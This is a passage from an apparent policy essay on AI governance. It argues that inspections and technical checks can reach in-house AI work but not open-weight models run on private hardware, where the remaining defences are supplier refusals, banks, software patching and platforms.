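| Synthesis screening | None directly; it checks a later step | Laboratories' orders | Suppliers pay, and some research waits |

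These tools help most with in-house work, because inspectors can examine it and whistleblowers can report it. With the right laws, a government could learn far more about this work than it knows now.

Technical measures help least when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Filtering training data can limit what future models know, and location checks might show where a server is, but neither can show how somebody uses a model on a machine they bought legally. To find that out, the state would have to search people's computers or require monitoring software on all of them. Either would put millions of honest users under surveillance to find a few dangerous ones, who would have the strongest reasons to evade it.

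For that activity, the only option left is to defend against the harm itself, and how well that works depends on the harm. A biological attack requires materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. Large-scale fraud has to move money through banks, which can stop a payment. Hacking may need nothing that anyone sells or approves, so the main protection is to fix software before an attacker reaches it. Someone who uses a private model to write threats or propaganda needs only a way to send them, and people may read a message before a platform can remove it.
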